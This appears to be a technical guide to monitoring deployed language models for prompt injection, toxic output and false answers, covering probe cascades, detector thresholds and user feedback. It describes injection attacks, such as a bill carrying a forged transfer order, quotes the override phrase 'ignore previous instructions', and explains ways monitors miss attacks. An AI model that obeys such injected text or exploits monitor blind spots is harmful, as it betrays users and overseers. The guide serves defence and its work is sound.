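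The system costs about 40 times less than running Anthropic's earlier single classifier on every exchange. Replacing the one-third-price first stage with a probe accounts for about a factor of eight, consistent with the table (43% / 5.5%). The newer second-stage classifier accounts for about a factor of three, so an operator wouldn't get that saving from cascading alone.

Adding the probe doesn't seem to have weakened the protection. Testers found one serious weakness in 198,000 attempts, compared with five in 569,000 for the older cascade without a probe. The lower rate could easily be chance, because at the older cascade's rate they would have expected only 1.7 weaknesses in 198,000 attempts.

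Google uses activation probes to check prompts sent to Gemini. Kramár and colleagues compared their chosen probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash as a judge, using a weighted error rate that counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as much as a missed attack. The rate was 2.0% for Flash and 2.6% for the probe, which costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run. A cascade, in which the probe escalates some prompts to Flash, had a lower error rate than Flash alone at about one fiftieth of the cost, although the error bars overlap. Elsewhere they report escalating about 8% of cases, which would suggest a cost of about one twelfth of Flash's. The saving can be larger if the escalated prompts are shorter than average, and the test prompts varied from a few words to about a million tokens.

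Anthropic's system targets misuse for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and Google's targets misuse for cyberattacks. Their results show that a probe followed by a language model works at production scale, but they don't measure how well it would catch prompt injection or toxic output. The same is true of OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), which describes internal monitoring that uses probes first and then a model-based reviewer.

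### Short attacks in long inputs

Google's biggest difficulty was length. Suppose a 10,000-token prompt contains a harmful request of 100 tokens. If those tokens score 5 each and the rest score −2, the average is −1.93, and the prompt looks harmless. Kramár and colleagues trained most of their probes only on short prompts and then tested them on very long ones. These are some of the results, in percent:

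| How the probe combines token scores | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 13.7 | 99.1 | 0.5 |
| Learned weighted average | 10.0 | 87.9 | 0.0 |
| Highest single-token scores | 15.3 | 0.4 | 7.8 |
| Highest weighted average in any 10-token window | 8.6 | 3.0 | 1.2 |
| Learned weighted average, also trained on long prompts | 9.4 | 1.3 | 1.2 |

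Taking the highest score avoids the dilution but gives a long prompt more chances to cause a false alarm. The ten-token window is a good compromise. Training on long prompts worked about as well but made training 22 times as expensive.

An injection hidden in a long email thread raises the same problem. Kramár and colleagues didn't test injections, but operators should be suspicious of any probe that averages over a whole document, and should test it with attacks planted in their longest documents.

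The chosen probe also missed 42% of attacks that a language model had rewritten as stories, while Flash missed 21%. Under the two-threshold rule, Flash can catch an attack the probe missed only if the probe's score is above τ₁.

### Injection probes that learn the conversation

Kale and Vishwanath (2026) study probes for injection itself in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*. They note that Anthropic already runs injection probes on tool outputs in many of its products. Their own tests use six open models as agents in AgentDojo, the benchmark of agent tasks that Liu also used.

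Injection probes are usually tested on agent runs that contain an attack, with the moment just after the agent reads the injected text labeled positive and every other moment labeled negative. Probes reach AUCs between 0.97 and 1.00 on this test. Kale and Vishwanath trained a classifier on seven numbers that describe only the agent's position in the conversation and the lengths of the prompt and tool outputs. Without access to the text or the model, it still reached AUCs between 0.91 and 0.98. Injections in AgentDojo arrive at predictable moments and usually make the tool output longer, so a probe can score well without detecting any injection.

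They therefore compared cases from the same moment of the same task. In one task, the user asks the assistant to pay a bill:

- In the attack, the bill contains a formatted message, signed with the user's name, that orders a transfer to the attacker.
- The clean twin is the same bill without the message.
- The look-alike has the same formatting and signature, but the message only says that a planning meeting has moved to Friday.
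- The harmless instruction is an ordinary request to a person, such as to bring a laptop to a workshop.
- The plain-text attack orders the transfer without any special formatting.

To remove the shortcuts, Kale and Vishwanath added clean runs (including the twins) and look-alikes to the training data as harmless examples, and plain-text attacks as positive examples. The table shows median percentages over the six models for three probes. "Known" applications appeared in training, but most of the user tasks in the test didn't. The first four results use a threshold of 0.5. The last column uses a threshold that flags 1% of normal tool outputs in the training applications, and counts only attacks that the agent carried out.

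| Applications | Probe | Clean twins flagged | Look-alikes flagged | Harmless instructions flagged | Plain-text attacks caught | Successful attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known | Standard | 80 | 98 | 90 | 98 | 79 |
| Known | Better classifier, same data | 59 | 95 | 81 | 97 | 91 |
| Known | Better classifier, matched data | 17 | 11 | 33 | 96 | 95 |
| New | Standard | 70 | 94 | 82 | 95 | 80 |
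| New | Better classifier, same data | 39 | 81 | 58 | 89 | 69 |
| New | Better classifier, matched data | 6 | 10 | 15 | 58 | 82 |

In known applications, the matched data accounts for most of the drop in false alarms, and the better classifier accounts for most of the increase in successful attacks caught. Each kind of harmless example mainly reduces false alarms on examples of the same kind. Adding only twins reduced false alarms on twins from 57% to 22% but left 89% of look-alikes flagged. Adding only look-alikes reduced false alarms on look-alikes from 96% to 12% but left 37% of twins flagged. Adding the same number of clean examples from other points in the conversation helped much less than adding twins.

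None of the probes were trained on harmless instructions, and the matched probe still flagged a third of them in known applications. This column is probably the most relevant one for an email assistant, because its tool outputs are full of requests between colleagues.

### Moving a probe to a new application

In applications not seen in training, the matched probe kept its low false-alarm rate, but its detection rate depended heavily on the model. With the threshold set to flag 5% of clean twins, it caught 96% of attacks on Qwen3-8B and 31% on Qwen3.5-9B, so an operator can't assume a training recipe that works on one model will work on another.

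The threshold also has to suit the application. When Kale and Vishwanath set it to flag 1% of normal outputs in the new application, the standard probe caught 87% of successful attacks and the matched probe caught 74%. Most clean twins score below such a strict threshold, so it hides most of the standard probe's tendency to flag them. The matched probe still has an advantage where harmless instructions are common. If a quarter of normal outputs contained one, the matched probe would send 33,000 of every million outputs to the second check, compared with 54,000 for the standard probe.

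Many of the missed attacks would have done no damage. For four of the six models, the agent followed far fewer of the attacks that the matched probe missed than of those the probe caught.

Kale and Vishwanath also calculated how long a cascade's second checks would take for a million tool outputs, 1% of which carry attacks, at one second per check. Checking every output would take 278 hours. At the default threshold in known applications, the standard probe would reduce this to 88 hours and the matched probe to 21. With a threshold that flags 1% of normal outputs in the training applications, either probe would need about 6 hours. Setting the threshold this way therefore saves more second checks than improving the training data, although the matched probe catches more attacks in those 6 hours.

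A simple text classifier, trained on the matched data and using only word counts from the latest tool output, was a strong competitor to the probe. In known applications, it caught every successful attack for the typical model and flagged 8% of clean twins. AgentDojo reuses the same attacker accounts within each application, so the classifier may partly have memorised an account number. In new applications, it caught 38% of successful attacks with the old threshold and 87% after recalibration on the new application's traffic. At the default threshold, it flagged none of the plain-text attacks in new applications, while the matched probe flagged 58%. The study doesn't compare probes with trained text detectors such as Prompt Guard 2, or test attackers who try to evade the probe, so it doesn't establish that an operator needs access to activations to catch injections.

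### Monitoring without attack examples

*Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (Min, Pham and Sun, 2026) describes a monitor that is not trained on attacks. It measures how much the activation at the end of the prompt changes from each layer to the next, compares these changes with those on clean examples, and flags the prompt if the overall pattern is unusual enough.

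In BIPIA's emails and programming questions, the monitor flagged every injected instruction to do an unrelated text task, on all four models. Each calibration used only 80 clean examples from the same benchmark. Injected code was harder to detect in programming questions, where the detection rate ranged from 43% to 100% depending on the model. Longer inputs didn't explain the higher scores.

In separate tests on models with hidden backdoors, the monitor flagged 12% to 16% of clean inputs on average. A first stage can tolerate that rate, though it would be unacceptable in a detector that blocks requests. If the monitor uses almost no compute and escalates 15% of traffic, the cascade needs about 15% of the compute required to run the second stage on everything. Clean email from a new customer may also look unusual, so the operator would have to measure the escalation rate on its own traffic.

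### Probes for toxic output

There is less evidence on toxicity. In *Undercurrent*, Khatri (2026) trained linear probes on GPT-2, a small model from 2019, using 2,000 online comments. The probes had AUCs between 0.82 and 0.85. One probe scored an insult at 0.991 and stopped the model after a single token. Khatri presents this as a demonstration of the software and says it isn't a toxicity detector. The probe also ran on the end of the prompt, so it scored what the user had written, not the model's answer.

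An operator that wants to stop an answer at the right place should train its probe on labelled passages instead of labelled whole conversations. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, Reflection AI, 2026) compared the two kinds of label. Probes were scored on how well they located harmful passages in the model's own output at low false-positive rates, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They scored 0.86 with passage labels and 0.61 with whole-conversation labels. Whole-conversation labels were slightly better for deciding whether a conversation contained any harm. The study covers cyber misuse, but the same reasoning applies to abuse, because a label on a whole conversation doesn't identify which sentence was abusive.

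### Running probes on live traffic

Undercurrent is open-source software for running probes while a model serves users. An inline probe runs as part of generation and can stop the request. An asynchronous probe runs alongside generation and can raise an alarm without delaying the answer.

If an inline probe takes too long, the operator must either let the text through (fail open) or stop the request (fail closed). Failing closed makes sense before a payment, while failing open may be better for a check on tone. If an asynchronous probe is too slow, it must either skip tokens or hold up the model. Khatri tested one that took about twice as long per token as the model. It skipped about half the tokens, or reduced output by 53% when the software made the model wait. The log should record any skipped tokens so that a partly checked answer doesn't count as clean.

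Serving software such as vLLM processes tokens from many users' requests together, and the mixture changes at every step. The probe software has to match each row of activations to its request, or it may stop the wrong person's answer. Some models also store part of the activation separately, so a program that doesn't account for this reads the wrong numbers without causing an error. Undercurrent's tests therefore compare the activations it captures from vLLM with those from simpler software running the same model. vLLM also generates at least one more token before a request stops, so the application should hold back text until the score for that text arrives.

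The probe itself requires very little computation, but serving it alongside a model adds overhead. Alfano and colleagues ran a probe with about 350,000 parameters on a large model served by four GPUs to 64 simultaneous users, and released each token only after the probe had scored it. When the probe shared a GPU with the model, output fell by 4.8% and the median wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. When the probe had its own fifth GPU, output fell by only 0.6%, but the setup used 25% more hardware, so output per GPU fell by about 20%. Sharing a GPU was therefore more efficient. Khatri measured overhead using GPT-2 on a laptop processor, so those results are a poor guide to overhead in a production system.

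Activation probes require access to the model's internals, so an operator that rents a closed model has to rely on whatever probes the supplier runs. The operator can still build a cascade from text detectors, for example by running Prompt Guard 2 on every tool output and an LLM judge on those with suspicious scores. A text detector can also stay in place when the main model changes, whereas a probe is fitted to one model's activations and has to be retrained on the new model's activations before release.

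## Setting the alarm threshold when attacks are rare

Many of the tests described so far set each detector to flag about 1% of harmless texts. Whether that is low enough depends on how common attacks or toxic texts are in real traffic (the base rate). If one message in ten is an attack, a 1% false-positive rate matters little. If only one in 100,000 is, nearly every alarm is false.

### How often injections occur

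The best measurement covers the public web rather than the traffic of a deployed model. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched 1.2 billion addresses from an October 2025 snapshot of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, for 3,963 phrases such as "ignore previous instructions". After checking the context of the 27,860 matches, they confirmed 12,075 as instructions aimed at a machine. The rest included tutorials and source-code examples. The confirmed injections were on 9,676 pages, or about 8 pages per million.

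Many of the texts in that count would not harm an office assistant. Nearly half of the injections were in HTTP headers, the information a server sends with a page, which many applications drop before the model reads anything. Others came from site owners who wanted to stop AI scrapers from reusing their content. In a larger collection that added pages from two other search tools, only 13 of 15,387 injections tried to extract a system prompt or other secrets.

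The phrase search also misses disguised injections and most of those in other languages, and the archive lacks pages behind a login and pages that a site shows only to AI agents. Eight per million is therefore a lower bound for the web. It isn't an estimate for any particular agent, because agents don't read pages at random, and job-listing and shopping sites had higher rates even among popular sites.

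Other published counts have no denominator. Google ran a similar search on several Common Crawl snapshots, using phrases first, then its Gemini model, then human reviewers. Most texts found by a simple search were harmless, such as security articles about injection. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google didn't publish the starting rate.

Microsoft (2026) reviewed AI-related links in email traffic for 60 days and found 50 distinct prompts from 31 companies. The links, typically behind a "Summarize with AI" button, open an assistant with a prewritten prompt that also tells it to remember the company as a trusted source. Microsoft counted each distinct prompt once, whether it appeared in one email or a million. Forcepoint's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* and a report by the security company Palo Alto Networks describe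 real cases, which show that attackers are trying prompt injection but don't help to set a threshold.

### How often chats are toxic

There is more data on toxicity because researchers can run a detector over collections of real chats. *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) offered people free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, without an account, if they agreed to the release of their conversations. *ShareChat* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) collected conversations that users of ChatGPT, Perplexity, Grok, Gemini and Claude had shared through public links. Both studies used Detoxify, an open toxicity classifier, and OpenAI's moderation endpoint. The table gives the percentage of messages that each tool flagged.

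| Collection | Users' messages: Detoxify | Users' messages: OpenAI | Models' answers: Detoxify | Models' answers: OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | 8.1 | 6.1 | 3.9 | 5.2 |
| ShareChat | 4.1 | 2.9 | 1.6 | 3.2 |

These are the shares that the tools flagged, so they include false alarms and leave out anything toxic that the tools missed. The two tools also often flag different messages. In WildChat, at least one of them flagged 10.5% of users' messages, but both flagged only 3.7%. When Zhao and colleagues read messages that only one tool had flagged, most were toxic, so either tool alone would have missed many toxic messages. In ShareChat, Claude has the highest rate of toxic answers according to Detoxify (6.4%, from a small sample) but an average rate according to OpenAI's tool (3.1%).

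Much of the flagged content is not abuse, since 88.5% of the WildChat user messages that OpenAI's endpoint flagged were sexual. Without them, the flagged share falls from 6.1% to about 0.7%. An operator that permits adult fiction but forbids harassment should start from a rate closer to 0.7%.

How people joined each collection also affects what it contains. Anonymous free access probably attracted users who wanted to test limits, while people who share a conversation publicly may leave out the embarrassing ones. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), which tests monitors that try to predict harmful behaviour by models, uses a base rate of 8%, the approximate share of malicious user requests in such collections. The paper describes this figure as only a stand-in for how often models themselves misbehave.

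### One million tool outputs

Suppose an agent's tools return a million outputs and 0.1% of them contain an injection, which is about 125 times the rate on the open web. Suppose also that a detector catches 82% of injections at a 1% false-positive rate, roughly what the best detector achieved in Liu's AgentDojo test.

- Of the 1,000 outputs with an injection, the detector flags 820 and misses 180.
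- Of the 999,000 harmless outputs, it flags 9,990.

Precision, the share of alarms that are correct, is 820 / (820 + 9,990), or 7.6%, so about twelve of every thirteen alarms are false.

If the operator could lower the false-positive rate to 0.05% and still catch 82% of injections, false alarms would fall to about 500 and precision would be 62%. At two minutes per alarm, review time would fall from 360 hours to 44. If the stricter threshold cut detection to 50%, half of the alarms would still be correct, but the operator would miss 500 attacks instead of 180.

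The next table keeps the detection rate at 82% and varies the base rate.

| Base rate | Precision at 1% false positives | Precision at 0.05% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 8% (the *PreAct-Bench* assumption) | 88% | 99% |
| 1% | 45% | 94% |
| 0.1% | 7.6% | 62% |
| 8 per million (web pages) | 0.07% | 1.3% |

The same detector can therefore look excellent in a test with 8% attacks and useless in production. A short formula separates the detector's contribution from that of the traffic. With π as the base rate, *d* as the detection rate and *f* as the false-positive rate:

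correct alarms / false alarms = π / (1 − π) × *d* / *f*

The operator can influence only the ratio *d* / *f*, which is 82 at the looser setting and 1,640 at the stricter one. *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark of tools that look for faulty citations, likewise notes that the base rate changes the tools' precision but not their ranking by this ratio. GPT-5.1 had a precision of 4.0% when 2% of citations were faulty, so its detection rate was only about twice its false-positive rate.

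A detector's score is misleading for the same reason. Suppose a classifier was trained on equal numbers of attacks and harmless texts, and its scores are accurate for that mixture, so 99% of texts scoring 0.99 are attacks. In traffic with 0.1% attacks, only about 9% of texts with that score would be attacks (multiplying odds of 99 to 1 by 1 to 999 gives 99 to 999). Akinrele and Gowda point out that neural networks also tend to be overconfident, which would lower the share further.

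Confirming a false-positive rate below 0.05% would take about 6,000 harmless outputs without a single false alarm.

### Setting a threshold with a guarantee

An operator that picks the threshold with the best test results may have been lucky with its examples. Risk control is a statistical method that accounts for this uncertainty. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) applies it to text that is still being written. The paper's scores run opposite to most in earlier sections. A high score means the text looks safe, so the alarm fires when the score falls below the threshold.

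After each step *t*, which can be a token, a line of reasoning or a whole reply, a separate model gives the text so far a safety score *s*ₜ. The monitor raises an alarm at the first step where *s*ₜ is below a constant threshold λ.

To choose λ, the operator collects *n* conversations that people have judged safe. For each possible λ, it works out R(λ), the share of these conversations that would trigger an alarm at any point. It then picks the highest λ that satisfies

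*n* / (*n* + 1) × R(λ) + 1 / (*n* + 1) ≤ ε

where ε is the false-alarm rate the operator is willing to accept.

With 999 safe conversations and a limit of 5%, the left side of the formula equals (*k* + 1) / 1,000, where *k* is the number of conversations that trigger an alarm. This must not exceed 0.05, so *k* can be at most 49. The operator therefore finds the lowest score in each conversation and sets λ to the 50th lowest of these 999 scores. If there are no ties, exactly 49 of them are below λ.

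The extra 1 stands for the next conversation. If that conversation is safe and comes from the same kind of traffic, its lowest score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking. It triggers a false alarm if it takes one of the lowest 50, so the chance of a false alarm is exactly 5%.

The method uses the lowest score in each conversation, so the limit applies to each conversation as a whole, regardless of how many checks it contains or how much the errors cluster.

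The 5% is an average over the sets of 999 conversations that the operator might have collected. The true false-alarm rate for a given set will probably be between 3.7% and 6.4%, and nearly half of the possible sets will give a rate above 5%. Schirmer and colleagues also test a stricter version, which keeps the rate under the limit with a chosen level of confidence. For 95% confidence, an exact binomial calculation would allow about 38 false alarms among the 999 conversations instead of 49, and their bound is somewhat more conservative.

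A lower false-alarm limit requires more safe examples. A limit of 0.05% requires at least 1,999, and with that number the formula allows no false alarms. With 20,000 examples, it allows nine. The examples must all be harmless. If the operator took 20,000 tool outputs straight from traffic in which 0.1% contain injections, about 20 of them would contain one. Most of those 20 would have suspicious scores and use up the nine allowed false alarms, so the resulting threshold would miss many attacks.

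### How well the simple rule works

Schirmer and colleagues first tested the rule on mathematical problems, where the alarm should fire if the solution is wrong. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 90% of the problems, and Mistral-7B, a much weaker model, solved 26%. A third model, trained to check mathematical reasoning, scored each step of the solutions. They compared the rule with e-valuator, a more complicated method that trains a separate classifier for every step and uses the whole history of scores.

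The simple rule kept false alarms within its limits, while one version of e-valuator exceeded the 5% and 10% limits on Mistral's solutions. The e-valuator monitors detected more of the wrong solutions, but much later than the simple rule, whose detections came about halfway through a solution on average. Early detection matters if the monitor has to stop an answer before the user reads it, but not if it sorts finished answers for review.

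They then tested two sets of harmful conversations. On FineHarm, a set of single exchanges, the simple rule's detection rate was close to 100%. On conversations in which testers had tried to provoke an older Anthropic model, it stayed below 80%. The difference came mainly from the scores. The FineHarm scores came from a classifier trained on the same dataset, which tends to inflate results, while the scores for the testers' conversations came from Llama Guard, a general guard model. A well-chosen threshold can't make up for a detector that gives harmful and harmless texts similar scores.

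Running a second model costs money, so Schirmer and colleagues also tried using the probabilities that Mistral assigned to its own tokens. They scored each step's safety by the log-probability of its least likely token, on the theory that a model assigns lower probabilities when it makes a mistake. At a false-alarm limit of about 30%, this score caught roughly half of the wrong solutions, compared with more than 90% for the external checker. There is little reason to expect better results on toxic output, since a model can assign high probability to every token of an insult.

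A 5% limit, among the strictest in these experiments, is also far too loose when attacks are rare. Among the million tool outputs, it would allow 49,950 false alarms, and at 82% detection only 1.6% of all alarms would be correct. The method works for lower limits, but Schirmer and colleagues' results don't show how many attacks it would then catch.

An operator can use the same formula to limit missed attacks instead, by calibrating on unsafe conversations and picking the lowest threshold that satisfies the limit. With 99 known attacks and a limit of 18%, the threshold can miss at most 17 of them. One threshold can't guarantee both rates, so the operator has to fix one and measure the other.

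### Estimating how many attacks there are

The number of alarms is a poor guide to the number of attacks, but an operator that knows its detector's error rates can correct for them. The flagged share *q* consists of detected attacks and false alarms:

*q* = π*d* + (1 − π)*f*

Solving for the base rate gives

π = (*q* − *f*) / (*d* − *f*)

If the detector flags 1.2% of outputs, with a false-positive rate of 1% and a detection rate of 82%, the estimate is 0.2 / 81, or about 0.25%. Small changes in the assumed rates alter it considerably:

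| Assumed false-positive rate | Assumed detection rate | Estimated base rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0% | 82% | 0.25% |
| 0.8% | 82% | 0.49% |
| 1.1% | 82% | 0.12% |
| 1.3% | 82% | Below zero |
| 1.0% | 60% | 0.34% |
| 1.0% | 95% | 0.21% |

The false-positive rate matters most because the estimate depends on the small gap between 1.2% and 1%. Suppose the operator got the 1% figure from ten false alarms in 1,000 harmless outputs. The true rate could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 1.8%, so the base rate could be anywhere from zero to 0.9%. To know the false-positive rate to within 0.02 percentage points, the operator would need about 950,000 harmless examples. Using rates from a published test is even less reliable. When Biswas applied three detectors to new kinds of text without changing their thresholds, the share of attacks they missed ranged from 1% to 97%.

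Reading some of the alarms gives a much better estimate of the base rate. A million outputs at a flagged share of 1.2% produce 12,000 alarms. If reviewers read a random 400 of them and find 68 real injections, then about 17% of all the alarms, or 2,040, are correct. Dividing by the detection rate of 82% gives about 2,490 injections, which is again 0.25% of outputs. Allowing for sampling error, the base rate is between about 0.2% and 0.3%. This calculation doesn't need the false-positive rate, but it still depends on the detection rate, and the alarms contain no information about the attacks that the detector missed.

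### When the calibration no longer holds

Risk control assumes that future traffic resembles the calibration examples. Traffic can change in several ways, not all of which have the same observable signs.

| What changes | Effect on the detector | What the operator sees |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks become more common | Error rates stay the same; precision rises | More alarms, and more of them correct |
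| A tool returns its data in a new format | The false-positive rate often changes | A jump or drop in alarms from that tool |
| Attackers find new wording | The detection rate falls | Fewer correct alarms, or nothing |
| The supplier updates the detector | Both error rates may change | Different scores on a fixed set of test texts |

A threshold calibrated on one group of users can produce many more false alarms on a new group. In Biswas's tests, the larger Prompt Guard 2 flagged 1% of harmless prompts in the collection used to set its threshold and 16.6% in another, though both consisted of ordinary standalone prompts. ProtectAI v2's rate rose only from 1.0% to 1.3% on the same two collections, so an operator can't predict from one detector how much another's false alarm rate will change.

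A change to the main model can alter the base rate of toxic output. In WildChat, the share of toxic answers fell sharply after June 2023, which Zhao and colleagues attribute mainly to OpenAI's model update on June 27. An operator that kept its old threshold would have seen precision fall, even if the detector was as good as before.

Watching the total number of alarms is not enough to detect a rise in attacks, particularly with a loose threshold. Suppose injections in the million-output example increase by 32%, the growth that Google measured for malicious injections on the web. At a 1% false-positive rate, the total rises from 10,810 to about 11,070, or 2.4%, which is easy to mistake for chance or a small change in the harmless traffic. At a 0.05% false-positive rate, it rises from 1,320 to 1,580, or 20%. An operator who wants the looser threshold for alarms can add a stricter one, used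 only for counting, to make a trend visible.

The operator should track the flagged share separately for each tool and language, along with the share of reviewed alarms that are correct. A doubling of alarms from the calendar tool can go unnoticed in the total if web searches make up most of it.

### Auditing the traffic that raised no alarm

If attackers find wording that the detector scores near zero, the number of alarms may not change. People have to read a random sample of the unflagged traffic to discover these attacks.

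*A Low-Cost Human-in-the-Loop Investigation of Toxicity on GitHub at Scale* (2026) includes an audit of this kind. A language model labelled discussions among programmers as toxic or non-toxic, and a second component flagged labels that were likely to be wrong. Reviewers then read 5,000 of the unflagged discussions. Of the 4,800 that the model had labelled non-toxic, 4 were toxic (0.083%, with a 95% interval from 0.023% to 0.213%). Three of the four involved a dispute over tone in a thread closed without a resolution, which suggests adding similar examples to the next test.

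The 0.083% is the share of passed texts that are toxic, although the study calls it a false-negative rate. It doesn't measure the share of toxic texts that the system missed, which also depends on how many it caught. Suppose a detector passes a million texts, 0.083% of which are toxic, and correctly flags another 820 as toxic. It has missed about 830, so its detection rate is about 50%. Across the interval for the 0.083% figure, the detection rate ranges from 28% to 78%.

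Audits need larger samples when attacks are rare. In the example of a million tool outputs, the detector passes about 989,000, of which 180 contain an injection. A random sample of 5,000 passed outputs would include 0.9 of these 180 on average, with a 40% chance of including none. Finding none would still imply that no more than about 0.06% of the passed outputs contain an injection, so if the detector caught 820 injections, its detection rate would be at least 58%.

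The operator can learn more from the same number of readings by concentrating on text that outsiders can write. Suppose 50,000 of the passed outputs come from public reviews and similar sources, and these contain 162 of the 180 missed injections. If reviewers read 2,500 of them, they can expect to find about eight. Because they read one in 20, eight finds would give an estimate of 160 misses in those sources. The other 2,500 readings should come from the rest of the traffic, in case the operator is wrong about where attacks arrive.

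Sampling only texts that score just below the threshold would take less work, but it would miss the attacks that the detector scores lowest, such as the harmless-sounding instructions that Prompt Guard 2 scored near zero.

Reviewers make mistakes too. A reviewer who wrongly reports an injection in one of every 1,000 harmless texts would produce about five false reports in a sample of 5,000, more than the number of real injections. A second person should therefore check each reported injection.

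The fix for a missed attack depends on its score. If the score was just below the threshold, lowering the threshold may be enough. If the score was near zero, a threshold low enough to catch the attack would probably also flag a large part of the harmless traffic, so the operator needs new training examples or a different detector.

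## Collecting client reports of false and harmful answers

Injection and toxicity detectors don't catch false answers, such as a polite reply that gives the wrong dose of a medicine, and reviewers who audit a random sample see only a tiny fraction of all answers. Clients read most answers, and some know the subject well enough to spot the model's errors. Their reports take little effort to collect, but they come from an unrepresentative minority of clients, and many aren't about errors.

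### The channels

| Channel | What it reveals about false answers | What it reveals about harm | What to store with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs up or down | Someone was dissatisfied, for an unknown reason | Very little | Identifier of the answer, account, time |
| Report form with categories | Which answers clients believe are inaccurate | Which answers clients found harmful, and why | Categories, comment, version of the form |
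| Correction or rephrasing in the conversation | Often what the client believes is right | Objections to tone or content | The messages before and after the answer |
| Support ticket or contract review | What the error cost, and whether it recurs across a client's staff | Complaints from people affected by an answer they didn't request | Dates, documents, the client's account of the damage |
| Outside researcher's report | Errors that follow a pattern | Jailbreaks and injections that someone tested deliberately | Exact prompts, model version, number of attempts |

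A thumbs-down can mean that the answer was wrong, slow, rude or a refusal. A form that lists possible problems helps narrow down the reason. The *OpenAI Transparency Report*, which Stanford CRFM published for a 2025 index of company disclosures, lists the options on OpenAI's public form: the model ignored the system message, or the output was inaccurate, not useful, harmful or something else. A form should let clients tick several boxes, since an answer that gives the wrong dose of a drug is both inaccurate and harmful.

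Business clients often report late. A law firm may notice only at a quarterly review that an assistant has been citing a repealed regulation. If the operator deletes ordinary messages after 30 days, it should copy the logged record into the case file as soon as a report arrives. If the operator keeps no messages, the client may hold the only copy and has to attach it to the report.

Outside researchers can supply the most reproducible reports, but the formal channels for submitting them mostly cover security. In 2025, OpenAI's bounty programme paid $200 to $20,000 for security flaws and excluded jailbreaks and hallucinations (false statements that a model makes up). Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* notes that Anthropic's promise not to sue good-faith researchers excluded model testing and content issues. Anthropic also ran a bounty for flaws in its safeguards against misuse,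 but did not make the terms public. A researcher who found that a model regularly misstated a drug interaction would probably have had to use the same feedback form or email address as everyone else.

### Who gives feedback

Few users leave ratings, and those who do tend to have had a bad experience. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) cites a deployed system whose estimated quality was 34% from raw feedback and 83% after correction. If these figures are shares of satisfactory answers, the gap would arise if dissatisfied users were about nine times as likely as satisfied ones to leave feedback.

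The paper builds its correction on post-stratification, which works like this:

1. Divide the traffic into groups of similar requests.
2. Estimate quality within each group from its ratings.
3. Average the groups according to their share of all traffic, ignoring how many ratings each received.

In an invented example, 90% of an assistant's answers are short facts and 10% are legal drafts. Users rate 1,000 of the facts, 90% of them favourably, and 4,000 of the drafts, 50% of them favourably. The raw average is 58%. Weighting each group by its share of traffic gives 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 50% = 86%, which corrects for users rating drafts more often than facts. It doesn't correct for dissatisfied users being more likely to rate within each group. To estimate that bias, the operator needs some randomly chosen answers with reliable labels.

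The product's design also affects who reports. Anthropic's published system prompt for Claude Opus 4 told the model to point unhappy users to the thumbs-down button. That probably adds reports from people who have already complained in the conversation, but none from people who believed a false answer.

### Feedback inside conversations

Many users who never press a feedback button still react to an answer in their next message. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, sorted these reactions into five types: praise, rephrasing the request, saying the answer is wrong, saying how to correct it, and asking for something missing.

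Researchers labelled every user message after the first for feedback in 34 randomly chosen WildChat conversations, all with at least two user messages. Feedback appeared in 30 of the 34 second messages and in 85 of the 86 messages from the fifth onward, and nearly all of it was negative. These rates are a poor measure of how often the model was wrong. Users who get a good answer often leave, so long conversations contain a disproportionate number of unsatisfied people. A request to add labels to a chart also counts as negative feedback, even if the chart was correct.

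People agreed fairly well on whether a message contained feedback (a Cohen's kappa of 0.70, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement) and less well on its type (0.60). GPT-4o-mini, prompted with examples, did much worse. It found only 36% of the messages with feedback, and 61% of the messages it marked contained some. The model is old, but an operator that uses any model to find feedback in conversations should first check it against a few hundred messages labelled by people.

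Users rarely praised the model. Liu and colleagues found that prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average, because some users thanked the model for complying with requests it should have refused. Refusals explain little of the negative feedback, since they made up less than 3% of responses whether or not users then complained.

Many complaints also reflect only one user's wishes, as when someone asks for a pasta recipe and then says that it should be vegan. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), who give this example in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, used a language model to separate such complaints from those that should change the answer for everyone. The model classified 47.9% of the complaints as relevant to everyone. A person who checked 165 of its decisions agreed with 86% and lacked the knowledge to judge another 7%.

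### Errors that clients don't recognise

People often ask a model a question because they don't know the answer, which makes it hard for them to notice a false one. They notice some errors only when the errors cause damage. In one of Don-Yehiya and colleagues' test cases, a database command meant to delete inactive accounts is missing its condition, so it deletes every account. A beginner would run the command without noticing the error because it looks short and tidy.

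Annotators who checked whether revised answers to difficult questions had fixed a planted error lacked the expertise to decide in 16 of 110 cases. This is the closest evidence on how often people can't judge an answer, though the annotators had more time and reason to look than a typical client. Clients may do better than these annotators in their own profession and worse outside it.

In a hypothetical example, a model gives one million answers, 2% of them wrong, and clients flag 3% of the wrong answers and 0.2% of the right ones. They therefore flag 600 wrong answers and 1,960 right ones. Only 23% of the flags concern a wrong answer, and 19,400 wrong answers get no flag.

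The 3% is an average, and it can hide a large difference between kinds of error. Suppose a quarter of the wrong answers are obviously wrong and the rest are so convincing that clients flag them no more often than right answers:

| Kind of answer | Number | Share flagged | Flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious error | 5,000 | 11.4% | 570 |
| Convincing error | 15,000 | 0.2% | 30 |
| Right | 980,000 | 0.2% | 1,960 |

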